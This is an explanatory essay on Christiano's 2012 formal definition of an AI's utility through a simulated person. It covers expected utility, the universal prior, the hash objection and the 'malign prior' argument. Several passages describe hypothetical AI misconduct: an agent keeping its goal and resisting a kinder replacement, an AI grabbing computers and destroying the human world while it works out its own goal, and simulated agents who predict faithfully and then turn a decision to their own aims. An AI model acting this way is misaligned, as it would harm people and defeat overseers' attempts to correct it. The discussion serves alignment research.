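# Whether a crude formal utility specification is enough for a self-modifying AI to adopt aligned goals

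## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment research is about how to build AI systems whose goals are good for people. One difficulty is that human values are hard to write down exactly enough for a machine to act on. Another is that a capable AI may be able to change its own program, including the part that states its goal. Writers on the subject usually treat this ability as a danger, but in 2012 a commenter in an online discussion suggested that it might also offer a way around the problem of writing values down.

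The discussion was about *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), an essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI's goal in terms of what a simulated person with an unlimited computer would eventually output. He did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without further restrictions would not obviously bring about terrible consequences. One reader doubted that the state of a running program could serve as the output, since utility might need a more abstract definition. The commenter replied that Christiano probably saw no need for the output to define human values. It only had to cause the outer AI (the one in the real world) to rewrite itself into a friendly AI, one whose goals are good for humanity, and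 a definition in a programming language might be enough for that.

The commenter suggested this in one sentence, as a guess at what Christiano had in mind. If the suggestion is right, a designer could get a good result from a definition far cruder than any acceptable description of human values. Whether it is right depends on what "crude" and "enough" mean, and on how an agent decides whether to rewrite itself.

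### Utility and formal specification

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with a utility function acts to make that number as high as it can expect. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to, it weights the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

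EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Take an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. One machine will certainly make 100 paperclips. Another will make 300 with probability one half and otherwise none, so its expected utility is 150, and the agent picks the second machine.

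John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, used a related result to predict how advanced machines would behave. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off. A machine that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove preferences like these, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximizes expected utility. The argument describes a tendency and does not show that every AI system has a utility function written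 in its code, and many have none. Christiano's proposal assumes an AI that explicitly maximizes a utility value, which is the single number that a fixed computation returns, rather than a function over outcomes.

A formal specification is a definition exact enough to be written as mathematics or program code, whether or not anyone can compute its result. "The digit of pi that stands 10^100 places after the decimal point" is a formal specification of a number. No computer will reach that digit by known methods, but an agent can still reason about it, for instance by giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. An AI can therefore pursue a goal whose exact content it has not worked out. Mathematics can also define things that no program can compute. For example, "1 if this program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever" is an exact definition, but no single program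 can return the right answer for every program. The reader who objected to Christiano's output worried that human values might likewise need a definition that goes beyond what any program can return.

A definition can be exact and still specify the wrong goal. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function is the number in the register, the specification is formal, but the robot can do very well by increasing the number without playing chess.

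### Three kinds of crude specification

A specification can be crude because it describes human values inexactly. It is then a direct specification, a definition that lists what is valuable, but the list has mistakes or omissions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an early and much-repeated example, in which an AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An inexact list is enough only if the outcome that scores highest on it is also good by the values it stands in for. Agreement in familiar cases does not guarantee this. Smiles are a fair sign of happiness among living people, but a powerful AI would search through all the arrangements of matter within its reach, and in most of those smiling faces do not indicate happiness.

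Muehlhauser surveyed work in moral psychology and neuroeconomics and concluded that human values are too complex for such a list to be promising. He recommended theories that define what is valuable by what people would prefer under ideal conditions. This is a step toward indirect specification, which names a process, such as a person's long reflection, and defines what is valuable by its result. The term "indirect normativity" in Christiano's title refers to this approach. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Indirect normativity* page gives the example of appealing to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

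Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A follows his decision but not his wish. A specification that names "the box Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was" gets him the diamond, even if its author doesn't know which box that is. Yudkowsky's proposal for AI applies the same idea to what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster.

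Such a pointer to a process is crude because it leaves out the values themselves. It is enough only if the process arrives at the right answer and the AI can form good beliefs about that answer early enough to act on them. Calling a process "volition-extrapolating" does not ensure that its answer is right. Yudkowsky remarks that one could apply the phrase to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Early beliefs matter because the AI might have a correct definition of what people would want after a thousand years of thought, but not yet have worked out the result. Until it does, the definition is of little use if the AI has no idea that people would object to having their cities dismantled for material.

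The commenter suggests an even cruder specification, which neither describes human values nor names a process for finding them. Its only purpose is to trigger self-replacement by making it worthwhile for the AI to hand control to a successor with a different goal or design. The utility could be a number with no moral meaning. For the trigger to be enough, handing control to a friendly successor must have a higher expected utility than every other action open to the AI, including actions nobody thought of when writing the trigger. The successor must also actually be friendly, and its values must come from somewhere else, since the trigger contains none. Finally, the AI must not do irreparable harm before the handover, while it still has no regard for people.

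A designer who relies on a trigger avoids the hard task of describing what people value, but must instead predict how a very capable AI will respond to an incentive, which is also hard. On the commenter's reading, Christiano's proposal gives that second task to the simulated person. The outer AI's original goal is a pointer to whatever the simulated person outputs, and the output is the trigger. The idea that an AI built on an indirect specification might eventually replace itself predates 2012. Yudkowsky had already written that keeping a friendly AI consistent with what people would want on reflection might involve its "replacing itself with something else entirely". In his scheme, though, the AI would do so because the people whose wishes it was working out would want it to, whereas an AI that responds to a trigger need not care what anybody wants.

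### Why an agent tends to keep its goal

Self-modification is when an agent changes its own code, including the part that states its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent can in principle do this if it is part of the environment it acts on and has versatile enough means of acting. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to prevent self-modification, because an improvement to an agent's algorithms benefits it for the whole of its future, which gives it a strong reason to get past any barrier around its code. Even an agent with a built-in aversion to editing itself could build a second machine to do the work.

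The same permanence gives the agent a reason to be careful with its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) lists several "drives", tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. One is goal preservation. An agent that judges rewrites by its present utility function tends to keep that function. Suppose the paperclip agent expects one million paperclips if it leaves its code alone, and is considering two rewrites. One would make it faster but carries a 10 per cent risk of a fatal bug. The other would replace its goal with human welfare, and the resulting agent would make only as many paperclips as people need.

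| Option | Paperclips the agent expects |
|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 1,000,000 |
| Faster code, same goal | 0.9 × 3,000,000 = 2,700,000 |
| New goal of human welfare | 20,000 |

The agent chooses the faster code and rejects the kinder goal. It may predict quite accurately that the rewritten agent would make people happy and be content with its new goal, but neither fact increases the number of paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same point with an agent that considers switching from paperclips to thumbtacks. When the agent decides whether to switch, it has only its current goal to judge by, so it is likely to keep that goal.

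Even a small change can fail this test. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, describes a chess robot that would resist being made to play checkers as well, because time spent on checkers is time away from chess. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still explains the argument with an agent that would end up with fewer paperclips if it came to want fewer. A designer can't avoid the problem by leaving the goal blank until a better one is ready. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent with no motivations would have no reason to do anything, including learn. An agent has to start with some values, and most values would lead it to prevent further changes to them.

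Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the claim that rationality requires goal preservation. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, they argue that an agent which abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends. Once the agent drops the goal, it is no longer one of the agent's ends, so the agent never neglects an end it still has. They may well be right about what makes an agent irrational, but this does little to support a self-replacement scheme. The paperclip agent compares its options by expected paperclips before the rewrite, so it would reject the kinder goal whether or not choosing it would be irrational. An agent that is merely free to drop its goal also has no particular reason to adopt a friendly one.

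### The puzzle for self-replacement

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored inside the agent. If the function takes a lot of storage, the agent may delete parts it does not expect to use. In a conflict, it may add a preference for retribution, even retribution that would harm the agent itself, and show this to an opponent as a deterrent. The third exception is the closest to what the commenter had in mind. Suppose an agent's utility is the total future time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting its stored function. Omohundro called the case obscure and doubted that anyone would want to build such a system, but it shows that a goal can give an agent a reason to get rid of that goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) accordingly lists,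 as one of the assumptions needed for the goal preservation argument, that the agent's reward function does not itself endorse self-modification.

An outside offer can have the same effect. Suppose the owners of a steelworks promise the paperclip agent four million paperclips from their plant once it adopts the goal of human welfare. That rewrite now scores 4,020,000, well above the faster code, so the agent makes it despite never having valued human welfare. This works only if the agent believes the owners will still deliver once nobody wants the paperclips, and if the owners can tell a real rewrite from a pretence. And if the agent could seize the steelworks and make five million paperclips there, it would do that instead.

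Omohundro's self-erasing agent also had a target that is simple to define, namely "zero", whereas "friendly" is not simple to define. A designer who could define "friendly" exactly could make it the AI's goal from the start, without a trigger. Any self-replacement scheme must give an AI that does not care about people a reason to become one that does, and that reason must outweigh its reasons for doing anything else. The scheme must also produce the right successor without containing a description of what makes a successor right.

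## Christiano's definition of utility through a simulated person

Christiano's definition of utility leaves it to a simulated person to describe what is valuable. H is a human mind, recovered from recordings of a real brain. T is a computer with unlimited speed and memory. U is the number that H outputs after working with T for as long as necessary, and the outer AI acts to maximize the expected value of U. Nobody has to build H or T, since the definition only has to be exact enough to give U a single value.

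When Christiano announced the essay on the forum LessWrong, he explained why he wanted such a roundabout goal. Philosophers might need a very long time to work out what is valuable, and people who face a possible catastrophe may not have that long. Those people could focus on surviving and leave as much of the philosophy as possible to someone with no deadline. He added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, in keeping with his verdict that the proposal does not adequately solve the control problem. He did claim that the definition was precise, so critics could point to the exact part they thought was wrong and others could try to repair it.

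### Recovering a person from brain data

Under Christiano's definition, researchers would record a volunteer's brain by neuroimaging, and H would be the simplest program that explains the recordings. No one would have to write a program that behaves like a particular person, which no one can yet do. The definition picks out H by a search over all possible programs. No real machine could complete this search, but a definition can refer to its result, just as it can refer to a digit of pi that no one has computed.

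Many programs fit any finite set of recordings. One of them simply stores the recordings and prints them, which gives a perfect fit but no useful prediction of what the person would do next. The search needs a rule that prefers programs which capture how the brain works. The standard choice is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It is a probability distribution that gives each program a weight which halves with every added bit of length, so a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long has the weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). For recordings D, add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with D:

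M(D) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)).

The probability of any one of these programs, given the recordings, is its share of the total:

P(*p* | D) = 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) / M(D).

Programs that fail to reproduce the recordings get a probability of zero. Suppose that only three programs reproduce them, and that these are 1,000, 1,003 and 1,010 bits long. The second has 1/8 of the first's weight, and the third has 1/1,024, so their probabilities are about 88.8, 11.1 and 0.1 per cent. A program for a human brain would be vastly longer, but only the differences in length affect the probabilities. The program that stores the recordings as a list gets little weight because it grows with every new recording, while a program that captures how the brain works can reproduce more recordings without growing as fast.

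The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language. Attaching a translator lets a program run in another language, so switching languages changes this length by no more than the length of the translator. The choice of language can still have a large effect, because a difference of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold and a translator is much longer than ten bits.

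One worry about this method is that minds are fragile, so a small error in the simulation might turn a sane person into a deranged one. Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a program with a small error soon makes a prediction that doesn't match the recordings, and the search discards it. This is a good answer for errors that affect how well the program fits the recordings, but the search could still select a program that matches every recording and then behaves differently when given access to an unlimited computer.

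*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post by a critic of the proposal, argues that decisions about how to model a brain involve hidden ethical decisions. A modeler might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, or keep it because the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. The modeler also has to decide whose brain to use, whether the simulated person can go for a walk to think, and how long to run the simulation.

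The search over programs settles some of these decisions. If hunger affects the recordings, a program that leaves it out will fit them badly, so the designers don't have to decide whether to model it. They also don't have to fix the length of the simulation in advance, because H decides when to answer. But they still choose the volunteer, the kind of recordings, and what H perceives while working. The critic is right that each of these choices could change the result and that none is purely technical.

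Christiano later wrote that other methods had mostly superseded modelling a person in a box, and that the box had never really been necessary. He considered it more important to define what someone values by what they would conclude in a favourable environment.

### The unlimited computer and the number it returns

T provides that environment. One LessWrong reader suspected that specifying an ideal computer would be as hard as specifying a safe AI that answers questions, because it would have to treat H well and not, for instance, alter H's mind to make something easier to explain. Christiano replied that T is simpler, since its definition only has to specify what the computer returns for each program H enters. One sufficient definition is that of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A formal description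 of the Python programming language running with unlimited memory would also be enough.

T therefore has no goals and no intelligence except what H programs into it. But with unlimited computing power, H could begin by building a pleasant place to work, then add colleagues by copying their minds or by simulating whole worlds like Earth and finding people there. The later work might involve minds unlike the original volunteer's. U is the single number between 0 and 1 that this process finally produces.

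Several readers found this last step confusing. Christiano's U is a utility value that takes no input, but one reader summarized it as an ordinary utility function, which scores descriptions of the world. Because U takes no input, the designer doesn't have to specify what counts as a possible outcome or which worlds the AI should care about, both of which are hard to specify precisely. But it is also less obvious how an AI could raise U. U can depend on the AI's choices only because H may use T to model the AI, and Christiano hoped that H would use this dependence to make the AI replace itself.

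The same reader wondered whether U would go out of date, since the definition starts from the brain of someone living now and people may one day drastically alter their own minds. Christiano answered that H only starts the process and can then simulate the kinds of minds that people might turn into. The reader still objected that the AI would mostly reason about these simulations without running them. But this objection confuses U with the AI's beliefs about U. Whatever H would learn from the simulations already counts toward the value of U, whether or not anyone runs them. The AI may not know that value, but it can learn more about it over time.

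### Programs that never stop

If H enters a program that runs forever, T never returns an answer, so H never outputs a number and U has no value. The designer could add a rule that sets U to zero in that case. But then U would be zero whatever the AI did, and an AI that knew this would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Christiano described the consequences of accidentally freezing the terminal as catastrophic. He called for care to make this unlikely, and conceded that no safety net could be complete.

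T cannot contain a program that screens everything H might enter, because of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed, called Checker. Someone could then write a program called Contrary that runs Checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary would loop forever if Checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if Checker predicted that it would run forever. Checker would be wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

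A reader pointed out that an endless loop in Python does no harm in practice, since the user can stop the program and start again. Christiano agreed that T could have a similar safeguard, such as interrupting any program that takes more than a million years. But he wanted H to be able to run calculations of any length eventually, and any fixed limit on the number of steps would prevent this.

The reader then suggested keeping the limit and giving T one extra instruction, called a halting oracle, that correctly determines in a single step whether any ordinary program stops. No one can build a halting oracle, but a mathematical definition can include one. With the oracle, H could find the result of an enormous calculation without running it. To learn whether the first binary digit of the result is 1, H would write a program that carries out the calculation and stops only if that digit is 1,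 and then use the oracle to check whether the program stops. H could get the other digits in the same way. Programs like Contrary cause no contradiction, because the oracle works only on programs that do not use it, and the step limit stops any program that does.

This repair works for the programs that H enters, but it does not help if H never submits a number. It also puts an oracle in the definition, so no ordinary program could return U, even with unlimited time. The reader thought that this would add little to the AI's difficulties, which seems right, because an AI that predicts H's conclusions from general knowledge of people does not need to trace the individual steps of T.

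The search for H also runs into the halting problem, since some programs run forever without reproducing the recordings. A purely mathematical definition can exclude them. But Christiano has described his definition as code that would produce the utility value if someone ran it for a very long time. For that to be true, the search has to end, for instance by considering only programs up to a certain length and running each for a fixed number of steps.

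### Acting on a number that nobody has computed

Some readers thought the proposal required a gigantic computer. One said it made sense only for a team that was desperately short of time but had the hardware to run something like AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that might be producing its observations. Without such hardware, he thought, researchers might as well solve the problem themselves as hand it to simulated people on imaginary computers. Another reader replied that the definition is a goal and does not have to be run, so a self-improving AI could start with it on weak hardware, as long as it could reason about the likely result.

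*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but has more than 10^29 digits, so nobody could write it out. Mathematicians still know a lot about it. By the prime number theorem, the share of primes among the numbers up to *x* is roughly 1/ln *x*, which here is about one in 9 × 10^29. An agent could therefore bet sensibly on the size of this number.

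Christiano argued that although nobody can work out U exactly, we can be fairly confident that it would not be high if the AI tortured people, because a thoughtful person would not reward that. No theorem connects the definition of U to such an estimate, so people have to rely on their knowledge of other people. An AI capable of the same reasoning would know to avoid torture, along with anything else we suspect would be bad according to U.

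For example, suppose that an AI guided by this definition is deciding whether to take a town apart for building material. If H would object, taking the town apart gives a U of 0.1 and leaving it gives 0.6. If H would not object, taking the town apart gives 0.8 and leaving it still gives 0.6.

| Probability that H would object | Expected U if the AI takes the town apart | Expected U if it leaves the town alone |
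|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The AI leaves the town alone whenever it puts the probability of an objection above 2/7, or about 0.29. It doesn't have to be certain or simulate anybody, but it does need some grounds for a probability that high, and an AI that couldn't understand the definition of H would have none.

Christiano wrote that the AI must understand basically what is going on in the definition. He noted a further assumption that the process works for the reasons people believe it does. An AI that found a flaw in the designers' argument would lose confidence in the conclusion, even if the conclusion were true.

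He relied on the same idea again in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from his blog on AI control. An AI that maximizes expected utility ordinarily needs to know which worlds are possible, how likely each one is, and what it means to ask what would happen if it took a given action. Philosophers have no agreed answer to the last of these. Christiano suggests that designers need not settle any of them. They might start by defining the utility of a world *w* as

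U(*w*) = the score that the designer would give to *w* after reflecting under ideal conditions.

He replaces this with a definition that scores actions:

U′(*a*) = the score that the designer would give to the action *a* after the same reflection.

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected U′. The process of reflection has to work out what the philosophers could not, and it has to understand an action's consequences to judge it. Christiano does not think this is too demanding, because the process only has to be as wise as the AI. If an action has a good consequence that the AI cannot foresee, the AI could not have taken it into account anyway. While the AI is unsure what the reflection would conclude, he expects it to take that uncertainty into account and behave sensibly.

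He admits that a real AI may not score actions one at a time, and he leaves open whether the idea would work in a different design. Scoring actions instead of worlds lets the designers avoid committing to a decision theory, but it doesn't solve the more basic problem that an AI may have no sound beliefs about the outcome of the reflection. Such an AI would still have no grounds for placing the town's probability above or below 2/7.

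### The hash objection

A commenter on LessWrong attacked this assumption with a thought experiment. A cryptographic hash function turns data into a scrambled string that is quick to compute, but there is no known practical way to recover the data from the string except by guessing. Suppose the designers replace the neuroimaging data in the definition with its hash, and add a first step that searches all possible data sets for the one with this hash. The hash has to be long enough that no other data set matches it. The rest of the definition, including H and U, stays the same.

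The designers can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because they remember that the hash came from a scan of a human brain. An AI that has only the formal definition cannot conclude this unless it can break the hash. For all it knows, the hidden data could be a weather record. Even if the AI reasons as well as the designers do, it doesn't know where the string came from, because the definition doesn't include that fact. It is therefore not safe to suppose, as Christiano does, that the AI can carry out any reasoning that we can.

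Nobody intends to put a hash in the definition, so the objection matters only if real brain data would be similarly opaque to the AI. A system that knows some neuroscience might easily recognize labeled scans in a standard format. A weaker system, or one that receives only a long string of measurements, might find the scans almost as opaque as the hash.

Christiano had already replied to concerns of this kind in the essay. Even if the AI cannot predict H by reasoning from the definition, it may notice that people are very good at predicting one another. It could then use their ability, either by imitating how people think about people or by asking them. In the discussion, Christiano added that the AI could also learn by watching.

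The commenter was not persuaded by either suggestion. To imitate human reasoning about people, the AI first needs a usable model of a human. The commenter doubted that it could build one from the definition with the computing power it might have at the start, which he put within about a hundred times what it takes to emulate a whole brain. He admitted that this was an intuition, not a strong argument. On the suggestion that the AI ask people, he wondered what it would ask and how they could answer when nobody knows how to formalize a word like "torture".

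This part of his case is weaker now, because large language models, which learn from human writing, can answer ordinary questions about what people would regard as torture, even though nobody has formalized the word and the models contain no emulated brain. An AI with that ability would not have to extract a model of human beings from neuroimaging data. It would still have to connect what it knows about human beings with U. If it believed the hidden data were a weather record, even excellent predictions of what people think about torture would not help it.

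The connection would be easy to make if the laboratory still had the brain scans, because the AI could compute their hash and see that it matches the string in its goal. If the scans were gone, the AI would have to rely on the designers' notes or their word. It would then be using physical evidence to settle a question about a mathematical object. People do this whenever they trust a printed table of logarithms, but it is less clear how a formally specified agent would do it. Christiano called this the sketchy part of the argument. He was unsure whether particular versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account, would allow such inferences. He expected that a proper formulation would, but thought the matter needed more work.

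The hash objection thus refutes the idea that a sufficiently clever AI could work out what to do from the definition alone. It does not settle whether an AI that can study the world around it would find out in time.

### What it might cost to find out

An AI may want to run the definition even if it does not have to. In the town example, an AI that thinks H would object with a probability of 0.9 leaves the town alone and expects a U of 0.60. If it could learn the truth before deciding, it would expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62, a gain of 0.02. At a probability of 0.5, the AI also leaves the town alone and expects 0.60, but if it could learn the truth first, it would expect 0.70, a gain five times as large. An AI with only vague beliefs about U can thus have a strong reason to invest in computers and use them to study U.

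A commenter argued that although the AI does not in principle need to run the program that defines its goal, in practice it might find no other way to learn enough about the result. It might then use up the universe if the program needed that much computing power. The damage would deter it only as far as it believed that damage lowers U, which is the kind of thing it would be trying to find out.

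The danger is easier to see in another participant's simpler scheme, in which the AI must run a simulated team of researchers for a set number of steps and then hand control of the world to whatever they have produced. The participant accepted that such an AI might destroy the rest of the human world in the meantime, because its goal would require it to keep the simulation running but not to protect the people outside.

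One commenter thought Christiano's version was less exposed to this problem. Christiano's AI would take over the world only if it had worked out that doing so would raise U. The commenter argued that an AI that could work that out could probably also work out that it should take over without destroying anything. He was more worried that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would not do anything at all.

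The participant with the simpler scheme replied that an AI of this kind might never leave its destructive phase and might consume everything without producing anything of value. He called such systems "eventually-Friendly", meaning that their goal is correct but its definition is so complicated that they act for a long time without knowing what it requires. The other commenter objected that an AI with a goal like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition could go through the same phase. The participant agreed, but thought that designers might be able to prevent this if they worked out some of the theory of human values before launch, whereas Christiano's AI would start without that understanding.

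The weak point in the optimistic argument is its assumption that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to interpret U. The first ability does not require the second. Computers, energy and security are useful for raising almost any number, so an AI could conclude that it ought to acquire them before it knew whether H would care what happened to the people in the way. The AI would have to learn about people before it became powerful, and the definition does not ensure that it would.

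A reader later asked Christiano why he had written a new definition of utility to replace the 2012 one. He said his basic concern was that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about anything so abstract, and he credited the reader with having pointed this out at the time. His newer definition relies on questions about the future that any AI capable of seeking power should already be able to answer.

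## How the simulated person could give the wrong answer

An outer AI that reasons well about U can still do harm if U is wrong. The search through programs might select something other than the volunteer. Or it might find the volunteer, but the volunteer might reason poorly about what to output.

### When the search finds the wrong program

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), published four months before the 2012 proposal, describes several ways in which a mathematical definition of a person can fail. One problem is that the shortest program that fits the data about a person may not model the person alone. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, that program may simulate the whole universe and specify where to find the person in it. This matters for H because T has to put the volunteer in a situation that never occurs in the real world. A program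 for the universe would continue the recordings with whatever the volunteer really did next, such as climbing out of the scanner.

Other agents could also cause a wrong answer. An agent with far greater resources could simulate the experiment and predict its results. If it also controlled the volunteer's surroundings, it could decide the results without the volunteer noticing. And an agent that realized others were trying to specify its behavior might change that behavior to influence them. Christiano thought a different measure of simplicity might deal with some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

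In 2016 he made a broader argument about the danger from other agents, which Mark Xu (2020) sets out at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Its conclusion is that much of the universal prior's weight may lie with programs that contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior.

Suppose two programs both reproduce every brain recording, one by simulating the volunteer and the other by simulating an unrelated universe whose inhabitants have deliberately produced the same data. If the second program is 10 bits shorter, it gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the first, or 99.9 per cent of the total if no other program fits. More recordings do not change the ratio as long as both programs keep predicting them correctly. Christiano's definition picks the simplest program, so it would choose the second even if that program were only one bit shorter.

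A program with a whole universe in it could still be the shorter one. Xu illustrates this with a programming language that ignores any letter not typed ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Writing a long program this way wastes a lot of space, so the shortest version is usually an ordinary Python program in quotation marks, preceded by a command to run it with each letter typed ten times. Any safeguards in the outer language then have no effect on the quoted program. Similarly, the shortest program that produces the brain recordings could work by simulating somebody else's universe.

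The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, and simple rules can produce complicated worlds if they run for long enough. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, takes only a few bytes in some programming languages. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, could cover the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading off the output. He thinks any program that fits the observations behind an important decision would need at least a million bytes. Nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, so the 16-byte estimate is speculative, but it could be far too low and the true figure would still be well below a million.

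Most of the length of the volunteer's program may go on directions, such as which person to simulate and at what moment. The agents can do much of the equivalent work themselves by studying which other universes contain people who rely on the universal prior and choosing the data worth imitating. The program that simulates them doesn't have to contain the results, because they do this research as it runs.

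The agents also gain by influencing only the important decisions. Xu supposes that these are one in a thousand, so agents who ignore the rest can give each important decision a thousand times more weight. This is an advantage of about ten bits, equal to the whole lead in the example above. The agents can also concentrate on people whose version of the prior uses a programming language in which the agents' own universe has a short description. Xu estimates this advantage at a factor of between a million and a billion, or another 20 to 30 bits.

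The agents can't travel to our universe, but they may want its resources used in ways they value. Their best strategy is to predict accurately until a prediction matters, then output whatever serves their aims. In Christiano's proposal, that moment comes when H first sits down at T. The search has already accepted the program by then, so whatever the agents write counts as the volunteer's answer under the definition. Xu considers a very similar case, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to build a utility function that will control the whole future. He expects that the agents would care a great deal about this decision and that the function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

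### Objections to the argument about agents

The program contains only the rules of the universe in which the agents evolved. The agents decide to switch from predicting well to serving their own ends, so the program doesn't need an instruction to switch. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts well.

Another objection is that agents in a simulated universe can't know where to write to influence the program's output. The program needs a rule for turning part of that universe into output, and the agents can't observe the rule. A critic of Christiano's argument estimated that the agents' plan would take 96 bits, including 40 for guessing the output rule and 20 for the chance that a civilization would attempt the plan at all. A program that directly gave extra weight to important predictions would need only about 30 bits. On these figures,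 the direct program would be favored over the agents' plan by a factor of about 2^66.

Christiano replied that the agents could try many outputs at once, and could choose ones that a short rule would pick out, such as the highest-energy events in their universe, whereas a camera on Earth sits at an arbitrary place that takes many bits to locate. He also thought that a rule for finding signals made to be found would be shorter than a rule for finding important predictions. The 20 bits imply that about one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The critic later cut the 40 bits to 25. The dispute depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody knows to within dozens of bits, and ten bits are enough to change the odds a thousandfold.

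The agents would also need enormous computing power to learn which recordings to imitate, and might prefer to use it for something else. Xu answers that some universes have far more computing power than others, and that the agents could use the same research to influence many universes. Christiano conceded part of the objection, saying that if a good prediction requires an exact simulation of history, the simulation could take so much computation that the universal prior is harmless once it is conditioned on real data. That would help with H, because the definition uses real recordings, which the agents' program must match bit for bit. It would help less with the outer AI's beliefs, since an AI that only reasons about the recordings can't check whether the agents would get every detail right.

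In 2024, a critic questioned whether agents could plan any of this. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can calculate it. If the agents simulate people who use something like it, the simulation has to include the agents' own universe, and it will run more slowly than the original. The agents would then learn which output they should have produced only after the time to produce it had passed. They could avoid this problem by estimating the answer without running the simulation. Christiano asks the outer AI to do the same when it reasons about U, so someone who thinks the AI can do this has little reason to deny that the agents can.

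The influence of many groups of agents with different aims might also cancel out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could have most of the influence over any given decision, because weight falls so quickly with description length. Even the influence of a hundred equally simple universes need not cancel out, since each could try to exert influence only one time in a hundred.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, a former skeptic of the argument, partly changes position. Wyeth had assumed that if the universal prior gives substantial weight to a simulation, we should too, so there is no attack to worry about. But the prior treats observations as a bare string of data, with no assumption that they come from a robot or a brain rather than, say, the inside of a star. A program for the real world needs extra bits to locate an observer, whereas agents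 who simulate only decision makers get most of this information without them.

Wyeth also quotes a reply by Wei Dai, who imagines a civilization that has the same physics as ours and builds a trillion replicas of our planet. A program that picks out one replica need not be much longer than a program that picks out the original, so together the replicas could far outweigh the real planet.

Still, Wyeth lists many conditions that must hold for the agents to succeed. Their universe must be simple, must produce intelligent life fairly early, and must give them plenty of computing power. They must also care a great deal about what happens in other universes. If the prior keeps predicting interference that never comes, the programs making those predictions lose weight, though only slowly. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign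 'in practice'".

One reason to doubt that the argument matters in practice is that any real machine would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may not apply to that approximation. This reason does not apply to Christiano's definition of H, which uses the prior itself. The danger may not be limited to this prior. David Matolcsi (2024) says in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about the universal prior. A reviewer of Xu's essay thinks the problem threatens any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

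An outer AI could also go wrong merely by believing that agents have captured the search. In the town example, the AI spares the town as long as it puts the probability of an objection above 2/7. Suppose the volunteer would certainly object and the agents would not care. If the AI is more than 5/7 sure that the search has found the agents, it takes the town apart, even if the search has found the volunteer.

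The most promising repair is to penalize slow programs. The "speed prior" does this by subtracting one bit for each doubling of a program's running time. A program that takes 2^60 times as long as a direct simulation of the brain loses 60 bits relative to it, more than the 30 to 40 bits that the agents gain from being selective, by Xu's figures. Xu is cautious about this repair, partly because Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has argued that even very fast programs could be malign. Xu also suggests making the programming language depend on precise historical details, so that the agents can't easily predict which version of the prior to target. Neither repair has been proven to work, but either one would make the definition of H safer with little downside.

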